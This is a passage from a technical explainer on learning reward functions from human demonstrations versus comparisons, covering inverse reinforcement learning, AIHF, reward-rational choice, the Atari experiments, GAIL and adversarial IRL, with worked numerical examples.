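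To place A on the scale, someone has to compare it with B or C. If B leads C by ln 2 and people prefer A to B in seven of nine comparisons, then A leads B by ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25 and must lead C by ln 7 ≈ 1.95, even though nobody compared A with C. Pukdee and colleagues find that two things determine how many comparisons training needs: this kind of connection between pairs, and the margin by which people prefer one reply to another.

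A single piece of data also moves the rewards differently. Start with a reward of 0 for every reply, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, and take one step of size 1:

| Data | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison, B preferred to C | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| One demonstration of B | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |

The demonstration of B lowers the learned reward for A, the best reply, because the demonstrator could have sent A and didn't. Most of the other demonstrations show A, so together they will reverse this. If the dataset contained only the demonstration of B, the reward for A would stay lowered.

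The agreement on ln 2 also depends on an assumption that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. A person who sends B twice as often as C when A is available must still favour B by two to one when A is unavailable. The person must also show the same preferences when comparing B and C as when writing them. A busy shop assistant might send C quite often because it is quick to type, yet prefer B nearly every time when reading the two together.

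### Writing an answer or judging one

| | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The person's task | Read two replies and pick one | Write a reply |
| Meaning of one label | This reply is better than that one | This reply was a good choice among all possible replies |
| Source of negative examples | Replies that a person rejected | The policy's own replies, which nobody has read |
| Main assumption | One reward lies behind all the judgements | The demonstrator usually does better than the policy |

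Zeng and colleagues write that demonstrations typically cost more to collect than comparisons, and some people who can recognise a good letter of condolence could not write one. But each demonstration rules out more possible rewards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) illustrate this in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* with a robot crossing a room with a rug. The reward has three unknown weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If a person compares a path across the rug with one around it, and both end at the goal, their answer shows only how they feel about walking on the rug. Demonstrating the path around the rug also gives evidence about reaching the goal, because the person could have stopped short of it, and about keeping the rug clean, because they could have taken a path that grazed its edge.

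The order reverses when both kinds of data are complete and free of error. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between any two trajectories leave strictly less uncertainty about the reward than optimal demonstrations do. A demonstration gives information only about trajectories that start in the same situation, whereas a comparison can rank trajectories with different starting points. Language-model developers rarely make such comparisons, since they compare replies to the same prompt. Even on one prompt, however, perfect demonstrations would reveal less than comparisons. The demonstrator would always send A, which shows that A is at least as good as B and C, but not which of B and C is better. In the kettle example, the demonstrations revealed the gap between B and C only because the demonstrator sometimes sent an inferior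 reply.

This makes demonstrations a poor way to learn what is forbidden. Li and colleagues single out safety, where a reward has to separate what is permissible from what isn't. If none of a thousand courteous replies to customers gives out another customer's address, that could be because doing so is forbidden or because nobody asked. One comparison in which a person rejects a reply that gives out the address is direct evidence that it is forbidden.

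In inverse reinforcement learning, the negative examples come from the policy. In a practical version, Zeng and colleagues treat each demonstration as the preferred reply and a sample from the policy as the rejected one. They fit the reward with the Bradley–Terry loss because the raw difference in rewards could grow without limit. The calculation is then the same as in supervised training of a reward model, but no person has judged the rejected reply to be worse. Zeng and colleagues assume it is worse because the demonstrator is an expert.

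A theorem by Pukdee and colleagues shows what reward comes out of this. If the preferred and rejected replies are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

up to a constant. In the kettle example, p₊ is the demonstrator's 70%, 20% and 10%, and an untrained policy gives each reply one third. The rewards are therefore 0.74 for A, −0.51 for B and −1.20 for C, which have the same gaps of 1.25 and 0.69 as before. As the policy improves, though, the two distributions move together, and once they match the best-fitting reward is the same for every reply. The exact demonstration likelihood does not have this problem. Its gradient falls to zero when the policy matches the demonstrator, which leaves the reward's gaps in place.

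The presumption that unwritten replies are worse applies only on average, which limits the harm it does. If the demonstrator and the policy send a reply equally often, training raises its reward as often as it lowers it, so the reward doesn't change overall. But real datasets often have one written reply per prompt, and the policy will almost never produce exactly the same words. Training then only lowers the reward of an excellent sampled reply, unless the reward function treats it much like the demonstration. The reward function has to learn that two differently worded apologies are both good, even though no one has labeled them both as good.

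Comparisons have their own weakness, which is that they can contradict the model developers fit to them. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people each rank three replies consistently. The first ranks them 1, 2, 3, the second 2, 3, 1, and the third 3, 1, 2. Two people prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss finds the closest available fit, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. Here, if all pairs are equally common, the closest fit gives the three replies equal rewards and predicts a 50% win rate in every comparison, although the reply preferred by the majority actually wins 67% of the time.

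Pooled demonstrations never produce such a contradiction on a single prompt. If the three people each wrote their favourite reply, each reply would appear a third of the time. Equal rewards would fit this data perfectly, so their disagreement could not be detected from it.

### Fitting one reward to both kinds of data

Both likelihoods depend on the same reward function, so developers can add their logarithms and fit one reward to both kinds of data. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons for Atari games and generally got much better results than with either alone. Li and colleagues developed a version for language models called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF).

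The usual pipeline uses the demonstrations only for supervised fine-tuning and the comparisons only for the reward model. AIHF instead repeats one cycle:

1. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward, with the usual KL penalty.
2. Draw a demonstration, a fresh sample from the policy, and a pair of replies that a person has compared.
3. Change the reward function to raise the demonstration above the policy's sample and the preferred reply above the rejected one.

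A weight w₁ sets the influence of the demonstrations. When w₁ = 0, the reward no longer depends on the policy, and the method reduces to the standard reward-modelling and reinforcement-learning stages.

Li and colleagues use a small calculation to show why the separate stages waste data. Suppose two replies are equally good. A hundred demonstrations split 50–50 between them, while ten comparisons happen to split 6–4 in favour of the first. The standard pipeline starts from a 50–50 policy and adds a reward gap of ln(6/4), so it gives the first reply 60% of the time. AIHF pools the data and gives that reply (50 + 6)/110 ≈ 51% of the time. The results are the same if ten demonstrations split 6–4 and a hundred comparisons split evenly. The standard pipeline stays at 60% in that case because the comparisons yield no reward gap to correct the fine-tuned policy.

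Raising the KL penalty could repair the first case by reducing the influence of a reward fitted to only ten comparisons, but no penalty setting repairs the second, because the error is in the reference policy. The same problem occurs in a larger example with 50 possible actions, where the demonstrations leave out the last few. The fine-tuned policy gives those actions a probability of zero, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty only rescales that probability, so it stays zero. AIHF can use the comparisons to restore them. Real language models never give a reply a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the effect is a matter of degree.

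In their first language-model experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on Anthropic's HH data. They set aside 10,000 preferred replies to serve as demonstrations and used others for comparisons. A separate reward model then scored the trained policies:

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Standard pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 |
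| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.46 | 0.47 |

DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Doubling the number of comparisons helped the standard pipeline considerably but barely helped AIHF, which suggests that the demonstrations were making up for scarce comparisons. But these demonstrations were replies that a 52-billion-parameter model had written and people had preferred, so the experiment didn't test demonstrations written by humans. The judge was itself a learned reward model, with its own errors.

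A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat, a set of AI-generated dialogues. Reinforcement learning did not fit on the available hardware, so the researchers used the learned reward to pick the best and worst of several sampled replies, then trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. Across six benchmarks, AIHF averaged 64.8%, ordinary DPO 63.2% and the starting model 59.5%.

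Li and colleagues also tested the reward functions on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. AIHF's reward, learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, was right 72.6% of the time, against 71.2% for one fitted to comparisons alone. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell by about a percentage point in both chat categories and barely changed on safety.

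The clearest case for combining demonstrations with comparisons comes from simulated robots. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the compared runs averaged about 7,200 and 9,400 points, while the demonstrations averaged 11,600. The comparisons showed which of two mediocre runs was better but included no examples of excellent running. On this robot and two others, AIHF, which uses both kinds of data, started from a random policy and overtook the standard pipeline. The standard pipeline started from a policy trained to imitate the demonstrator and improved little.

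Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that existing methods waste information by modelling only the difference between a preferred and a rejected reply, and by giving a reward only at the end of a text. Their method learns a probability distribution over the reward at each token. For demonstrations, the objective favours the tokens in the text, keeps the rewards close to a distribution chosen in advance, and ties each reward to the change in expected future value from one token to the next. For comparisons, it adds a term that makes the rejected text less likely. In their experiments, this beat Bradley–Terry fitting both at modelling rewards and in the reinforcement learning that followed. The method gives each text its own reward, but the overall level of those rewards comes from the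 distribution chosen in advance, because neither demonstrations nor comparisons determine it.

### All feedback as a choice from some set of options

Jeon and colleagues generalise the idea behind these combined methods. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice, and ask what the person could have done instead. Their framework, reward-rational choice, has two ingredients. The first is the set of options C. The second is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into behaviour that a reward function can score. If c is the option the person chose, its probability is

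$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp\big(r(\psi(c))/\beta\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(r(\psi(c'))/\beta\big)}$$

where a small β describes someone who nearly always picks the best option. In a comparison, C contains the two outputs on display. In a demonstration, it contains everything the person could have done. Neither needs any translation, so ψ leaves the option as it is.

Other kinds of feedback have to be translated into choices between options. A person who can switch off a robot chooses between pressing the off button and doing nothing. Pressing the button corresponds to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the robot finishing its planned path. If the person presses the button, the robot can infer that standing still has the higher reward. When a shop assistant edits a model's draft before sending it, the options are the edited version and the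 original, so the edit provides a comparison without anyone having to ask for one. Praise and blame also fit if the robot treats blame as a preference for what the person had expected it to do.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) later applied the framework to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. Numerical ratings fit least easily because the options are the possible scores for one trajectory, and every score maps to that same trajectory. The formula alone would therefore make all scores equally likely. Connecting the score to the reward requires something more, such as the squared error used in regression.

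If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, and each kind of feedback can have its own β. Apart from the weighting, AIHF's objective is the logarithm of such a product for demonstrations and comparisons. One can also use the framework to choose which kind of feedback to request next, by calculating which should reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. In the simple environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at first, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments.

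The calculation depends on getting C right. There is little risk of getting it wrong with a comparison, because the developer chose the two options and showed them to the person. With a demonstration, the developer has to guess what the person's options were. If the shop assistant was not allowed to offer refunds, reply A was never an option, and a model fitted on the assumption that it was will wrongly learn from the assistant's bare apologies that not getting a refund is better for customers.

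## Which actions the reward function gets to see

In the usual pipeline, the policy writes both of the replies that a person compares. If the policy never writes a good reply, people never score one, and the reward function has to score any good reply that appears later without having trained on an example. A demonstration adds a good reply to the training data whether or not the policy would have written it.

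### How often a rare good reply turns up

Suppose the policy produces the right reply to a prompt once in 1,000 tries, and people score 500 of its samples. The chance that the right reply is among them is

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 0.39$$

In the other 61% of cases, the reward function's value for the right reply is a guess based on other replies. One demonstration is certain to supply the right reply, while sampling would take about 3,000 scored replies to have a 95% chance of producing it, and ten times as many if it were ten times as rare.

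Developers rarely score 500 replies to one prompt. If a single policy had written all of UltraFeedback, with four replies to each of 64,000 prompts, each prompt would have a 0.4% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand reply. But about 256 prompts would include one, and a reward function might learn from those what good replies have in common. The whole dataset would probably contain no one-in-a-million replies. The coverage argument is therefore strongest for very rare replies, and for prompts whose best reply has little in common with good replies to other prompts.

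The gap matters because reinforcement learning samples far more replies than people can read. A run that samples a million replies will produce about 1,000 of the one-in-a-thousand kind, and the reward function determines whether they become more or less likely. Under the closed-form policy from earlier, with β = 1 and a reward of 0 for every other reply, a reward of 7 raises the right reply's probability from 0.1% to 52%. If the reward function wrongly gives that reply 0, its probability stays at 0.1%, and a reward of −2 cuts it to about 0.01%.

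*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls for the reward model to be accurate in situations the policy has never visited, so that it can draw the policy towards good ones and keep it away from bad ones. But machine-learning models usually predict well only on inputs like their training data. Many neural networks also extrapolate linearly, so the estimated reward can approach plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme.

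Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible replies. The reference policy splits its probability between the first two and never produces the third, and the only data are comparisons in which the first beats the second. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty never produces the third reply, however good it is. DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, can minimise its loss while giving the third reply almost any probability, because the comparisons don't include that reply.

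In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved a strict version of the coverage argument for DPO. If a high-reward response cannot occur in the comparison data, a training step leaves its probability unchanged. This can't hold exactly in a neural network, where training on one response also shifts the probabilities of others, but the data provide no way to check that those shifts go in the right direction. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) shows that an algorithm can use a fixed dataset to find a policy that performs about as well as any policy the data cover well.

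Errors about the best replies also do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, assumed that the true rewards of the reference policy's replies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the learned reward puts the same values in a different order. After training with a KL penalty, the policy then beats the reference policy with probability

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,g(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{\exp(u/\beta)}{\int_0^1 \exp(v/\beta)\,dv}$$

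where u is a learned reward, g(u) is the true reward of the reply that received it, and w(u) is the weight that this reply carries. The exponential gives nearly all the weight to replies with high learned rewards. With β = 0.01, a perfect reward function leads to a win rate of 99%. Reversing the order of the worst half of the replies leaves it at 99%, but reversing the order of the best half cuts it to 51%. The replies that matter most are the ones that the reference policy seldom writes.

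### New actions and new situations

Demonstrations can widen the data in two ways. One is by showing a new action in a familiar situation. For example, the policy may have answered thousands of messages about broken kettles without ever suggesting that the customer check whether the model has been recalled. An experienced shop assistant can add that suggestion to the data by writing a reply that includes it.

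The other is to show situations that the policy would not reach by itself. A learner driver who always stops on the slip road never meets motorway traffic, so nobody can judge how they change lanes. This problem is common in long tasks. If a policy has a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, so people will seldom see how it behaves near the end. A model that runs commands and reads the results has this problem, but a chatbot that answers single questions doesn't, because users supply the prompts.

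The same difficulty arose in game-playing systems before it did in language models. Sun and van der Schaar point out that winning at Go is a clear reward, but random play almost never earns it. AlphaGo, and later AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft, used records of human play to initialize their policies. Those systems already had a reward, but when the reward also has to come from people, a policy that gets further into a task gives them more varied behaviour to judge. However, demonstrations still tend to leave out the situations that follow the policy's own mistakes.

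### The Atari experiments

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. Their method had five steps:

1. Train the policy to imitate recordings of an expert game tester, with three to nine episodes per game.
2. Let the policy play, take pairs of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds, and ask an annotator which clip in each pair is better.
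3. In some runs, also pair each of these clips with a random clip from the demonstrations, and label the demonstration as better without asking anyone.
4. Fit a reward function to the labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, adding up the predicted reward over each clip.
5. Train the policy on this reward, collect new clips for the annotator, and keep alternating between the two.

The full schedule used 6,800 labels, including 500 from the initial clips. Step 3 added another 1,000 automatically labeled pairs. In most runs, the annotator was a program that chose the clip with the higher game score, which let the researchers run many experiments and measure the results exactly. The reward function received only what was on the screen, not the action, so it could learn from the demonstrations about new situations but not about new actions in familiar ones.

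The table compares runs that used the full schedule. The last column includes the automatic labels.

| Game | Demonstrator's average score | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from extra labels | 35,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
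| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

The researchers picked the first three games because exploring them is hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so sparse that most pairs of clips contain none, which leaves the annotator no reason to prefer either clip. The agent made some progress in these games only when it had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations led to better play than 6,800 labels without them. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped a great deal.

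These comparisons don't show whether the reward function itself got better, because the demonstrations also gave the policy its starting point and an extra term in its training kept pulling it towards the demonstrator's actions. The automatic labels are a cleaner test because they changed only the reward function's data. Adding them improved play in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, and made no significant difference in most other games. The clearest evidence is from Private Eye, where training on the learned reward made the policy much worse than plain imitation unless the automatic labels were included. We would expect this from the coverage argument in a game where the policy seldom reaches the good situations.

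Two other results point the other way. In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt because some of the clips labelled as better were worse. The demonstrator never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball behind it. Ibarz and colleagues also asked for labels on pairs of demonstration clips, to cover more situations, but this changed nothing. The contrast between the demonstrator's play and the policy's was what helped the reward function.

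In Enduro, the harm seems to have come through the policy. The demonstrator was poor compared with the agents, and gradually removing the policy's pull towards the demonstrator's actions improved scores. The same change lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

When contractors replaced the program as annotators, results were about the same in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised dying, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. More coverage could not correct the reward function, because the contractors' annotations reflected a different goal from the game's.

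### Who wrote the output and who judged it

The coverage argument is often an argument for inverse reinforcement learning, but most of it concerns where the data come from. People can score an output that another person wrote just as easily as one from the policy. Authorship and labelling are separate choices:

| | The policy wrote it | A person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges it | The usual data for a supervised reward model | Human-written replies with scores or comparisons |
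| The algorithm presumes its quality | The negative examples in inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations |

Some datasets contain human judgements of human-written text. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on one of them, SHP. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes using both model-written and human-corrected responses. Annotators rank several of the model's responses, then correct one that needs little editing. One reason the report gives is the coverage argument, that the corrected version makes up for the limited variety of the sampled responses.

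Having someone judge a demonstration has a clear advantage over presuming it is good, because the judge can decide that it isn't. For example, someone comparing clips from Breakout could have preferred the policy's tunnelling to the demonstrator's play. Comparing a human reply with a policy reply also puts both on the same scale.

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the cost of paying people to judge examples. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* estimated in 2018 that annotating every full-length film on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours of video, would cost about $50 million, assuming ten hours of work per hour of film at $10 an hour. Firms hold large archives of letters, code and support conversations that nobody has scored. Inverse reinforcement learning can use these archives without labels, which is an advantage if most of what they contain is good.

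### Measurements with language models

A controlled test would be to train the same reward model twice, once with human-written replies and once without, keeping the number of examples and the topics the same. Recent experiments approximate this in different ways, with mixed results.

Zhang and colleagues ran a version with a stronger model in place of the human writers. For medical prompts, they sampled pairs of responses either from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, then used it to train a policy. They evaluated the trained policy by how often GPT-4.1 judged it to beat a stronger version of the same model, and by its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria.

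| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model trained on Gemini's responses | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model trained on both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of Gemini responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Training the reward model only on Gemini's excellent responses made it worse. It then has to extrapolate to the policy's writing, which is nearly everything it scores during policy training. Adding Gemini's responses to the policy's own raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra responses taught the reward model superficial features that a language-model judge rates highly. The combined set was also twice as large, which may explain part of the increase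 in win rate.

The methods in the last two rows instead use the outside responses to write a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria such as whether the response says that the patient needs urgent imaging. GPT-4.1 read pairs of strong responses and wrote criteria that separated them, and a smaller model then checked the policy's responses against the list. A criterion about imaging applies to any author's writing, whereas a reward model fitted to whole texts can also pick up the author's habits. Zhang and colleagues add that other teams have successfully trained ordinary reward models on outside responses, with up to 20 million samples. Zhang's team used about 5,000, and notes that large collections are hard to find in fields such as healthcare.

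Human writing brings the same problem. *StoryAlign* (2026), a project to train reward models for fiction, first tried pairing human-written stories directly with stories by language models. Training converged quickly, but the reward model performed poorly. The paper attributes this to the large gap in quality and to surface differences between the two kinds of text. Once a reward model can tell the stories apart by surface features, it learns little more from such pairs.

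The project's researchers solved this by giving two language models the same premise and instructions but showing only one of them how the human author had continued the story. They labeled the guided model's story as the preferred one. Both stories in a pair then read like machine writing on the surface, and the human author's contribution was in the plot and the telling. The researchers checked only 20 pairs to confirm that the guided stories were better. This method and others produced about 100,000 pairs, including around 6,000 pairs of human-written stories ranked by reader engagement.

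Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of pairs that failed here, which compare a human text with a model's text. But its policy should soon learn the surface features of the demonstrations, and its new samples will then differ from them only in deeper ways. A developer who collects the policy's samples only once loses this protection.

Reward models are sensitive to who wrote a text. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they have a slight but statistically significant preference for text from the model they were initialised from. Reward models trained on preference data for the Tulu models, which included Tulu's own responses, also favoured Tulu's writing more than reward models trained on another dataset did. If every preferred example comes from a person and every rejected one from the policy, authorship alone predicts the label perfectly.

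How much outside data helps may depend on how good the policy already is. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used DPO to train Mistral-Base, a model without instruction tuning, on pairs of responses from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Mistral-Base did significantly better with these than with pairs of its own responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which already had instruction tuning, did better with their own responses. This fits the coverage argument, since a weaker policy's samples miss more good replies.

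Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately. Improving the preferred responses consistently improved the trained policy, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. This favours demonstrations, which supply the preferred responses. But like *InCo-DPO*, this work trained policies directly, so it measured the reward function only indirectly. The nearest direct measurement comes from AIHF, where adding demonstrations to comparisons slightly improved RewardBench accuracy, but a machine wrote those demonstrations too.

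### What a perfect demonstrator leaves out

Demonstrations add good actions to the data but give little information about how bad actions compare with each other. In the kettle example, a demonstrator who always sends A (an apology and a refund) never shows whether B (only an apology) is better than C (neither). With a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and a separate reward for each reply, the first training step raises the reward for A by 0.67 and lowers the rewards for B and C by 0.33 each, and B and C remain tied however long training lasts.

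An uneven reference policy can make the reward function rank actions in the wrong order. If the policy sends A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%, the first step changes their rewards by +0.7, −0.5 and −0.2. B then scores below C only because the policy sent it more often.

Features can break the tie. If the reward has one weight for an apology and one for a refund, B scores above C because B, like A, includes an apology. This ranking is correct, but it comes from the engineer's choice of features. With the same features, a copy of A that promises to refund the wrong order would score as high as A.

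The order of bad replies matters most early in training, because a policy that so far writes only replies like B and C can improve only if the reward function scores them differently. The order also matters when A is impossible, perhaps because the shop's refund system is down. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, mistakes about poor replies do little harm once training has reached its optimum, but they can hinder a policy before then. Demonstrations don't settle the order of the best replies, where that formula puts most of the weight, because the demonstrations aren't ranked against each other.

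Christiano illustrated the problem in 2016 with a tower of blocks. If a skilled builder always puts up a perfect tower quickly, an observer cannot tell how much quality the builder would give up for speed, or whether the builder would choose height or stability if the tower could not have both. A less skilled robot faces these choices all the time.

The robot may also be unable to use the demonstrated action. In another version of the example, the expert stacks fast and the tower stays up 99% of the time, but a robot that stacks at that speed knocks it over every time. The robot would do best to stack slowly, which the expert never does. An inferred reward could still favour slow stacking, but only if it gives a standing tower more weight than a fast finish, and the expert's behaviour doesn't show which matters more.

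*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) suggests that it may be impossible to recover a good reward model from demonstrations without other kinds of feedback, even where they are enough to learn a good policy. One remedy is to ask the builder directly, though the learner then needs a model of how a person's answers relate to their goals. Developers can also create bad examples by inserting errors into good responses. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* says that reward models trained this way often generalise poorly, because they learn the typical pattern of the edits. The policy's own failures are a more natural source of bad examples. A robot learning to stack will build many tall, wobbly towers and short, steady ones, and a person can say which is better without being able to build either.

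## Optimising the inferred reward

Training a policy on an inferred reward changes the policy, and its new samples may differ from the demonstrations in ways that were not covered when the reward was fitted. Most modern methods therefore refit the reward repeatedly as the policy changes.

### Two alternating steps

Zeng and colleagues write the whole problem as a contest over one quantity:

$$\max_{r}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\ y'\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

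Here y is a demonstration and y′ is a sample from the policy. The first step changes the reward function to widen the gap between their scores. The second step changes the policy to close the gap, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With enough demonstrations, the solution comes close to the one that maximises the exact demonstration likelihood.

The broken-kettle example shows why one round is not enough. The demonstrator sends A, the best reply, 70% of the time, B 20% and C, the worst, 10%. The Bradley–Terry reward fitted against an untrained policy was 0.74 for A, −0.51 for B and −1.20 for C. Suppose engineers freeze this reward and train with β = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy. The closed-form policy then sends A 91% of the time, overshooting the demonstrator's 70%, and sends B 7% and C 2%. Refitting the reward on samples from this policy gives −0.26 for A, 0.99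 for B and 1.69 for C, so the next round of training shifts the policy back toward B and C.

In this case, refitting moves the policy towards worse replies. C gets the highest refitted reward only because the policy now sends C less often than the demonstrator does. Refitting keeps the policy close to the demonstrator, which limits both how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward and how far it can improve on the demonstrator.

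### Training against a discriminator

The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced. They proved that if engineers infer a reward by maximum causal entropy, with no restriction on the reward function, and then train a policy on it, the policy takes each action in each situation exactly as often as the demonstrator. An engineer who wants only the policy can therefore aim for those frequencies directly. Exact matching is a poor target when demonstrations are few, because the policy would have to avoid everything the recordings leave out, so Ho and Ermon used a classifier to measure the mismatch more smoothly.

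The discriminator D takes a situation and an action and estimates the probability that they came from a demonstration. Training it means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]$$

(Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which makes no difference to the argument.) Suppose a pair (s, a) makes up a share p_E of the demonstrated pairs and a share p_π of the policy's. It contributes p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D) to the objective. Setting the derivative, p_E/D − p_π/(1 − D), to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

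$$D^{*}(s,a)=\frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a)+p_\pi(s,a)}$$

In the kettle example, D* against the untrained policy is 0.68 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.23 for C. The log-odds, log D*/(1 − D*), equal log p_E/p_π, the same log ratio Pukdee and colleagues derived for the Bradley–Terry reward.

Substituting D* into the objective leaves

$$2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_E,p_\pi)-\log 4$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them. It is zero only when the two distributions match, so a policy that minimises it imitates the demonstrator. In practice, GAIL repeats three operations: it samples trajectories from the policy, improves the discriminator by one gradient step, and updates the policy to produce actions that the discriminator classifies as demonstrated. A limit on each policy update keeps noise in the samples from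 throwing the training off course.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. For a humanoid learning to walk, GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one simpler task, Reacher. Although GAIL generally needed few demonstrations, it needed about as much interaction with the simulator as reinforcement learning on the true reward.

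When GAIL succeeds, p_E equals p_π and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input. It is then useless as a reward for training another policy, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Recovering a reward that engineers can reuse

*Guided Cost Learning* (2016), by Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, keeps the maximum-entropy likelihood and makes it cheaper to fit. Instead of finding the best policy for the current reward, it samples from the policy it already has and corrects for the difference by weighting the samples. Gleave and Toyer give the weight of a trajectory τ as

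$$w(\tau)=\frac{\exp r(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

where q(τ) is the probability of sampling that trajectory. Suppose the current rewards of A, B and C are ln 7, ln 2 and 0, and the policy still samples each reply a third of the time. The weights are 21, 6 and 3. Dividing them by their total gives 70%, 20% and 10%, which are the maximum-entropy probabilities for this reward, although nobody has trained a policy to produce them.

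The weights become unreliable when the policy seldom samples a high-reward trajectory, because the few it does sample then dominate the average. Guided cost learning therefore takes some reinforcement learning steps after each change of reward, so that the samples stay close to those needed to estimate the gradient. It also mixes in samples from an approximation of the demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer add that the method relied on several other techniques, including a form of reward function designed for goal-reaching tasks.

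Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Fu and colleagues, recovers a reward from a discriminator by fixing part of the discriminator's formula:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The policy's probability π(a|s) is already known, so training only has to learn f. The policy's reward is the discriminator's log-odds, which simplify to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). Maximising this is the same as maximising f plus an entropy bonus. If training succeeds, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but here exp f then equals the demonstrator's probability for each action. In the kettle example, f ends at ln 0.7, ln 0.2 and ln 0.1, with the same gaps as before, 1.25 and 0.69.

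In a task with many steps, this f can be too closely tied to the place where the demonstrator acted. A demonstrator in a maze turns left at the first wall because the goal lies that way, and f learns to reward the left turn. If someone then moves the wall, the reward sends the policy into a dead end. Fu and colleagues' second version splits f into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

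The function h accounts for the credit for making progress, and engineers keep g, which depends only on the situation, as the reward. If the true reward also depends only on the situation, g equals it up to a constant under certain conditions, including that the environment has no chance events.

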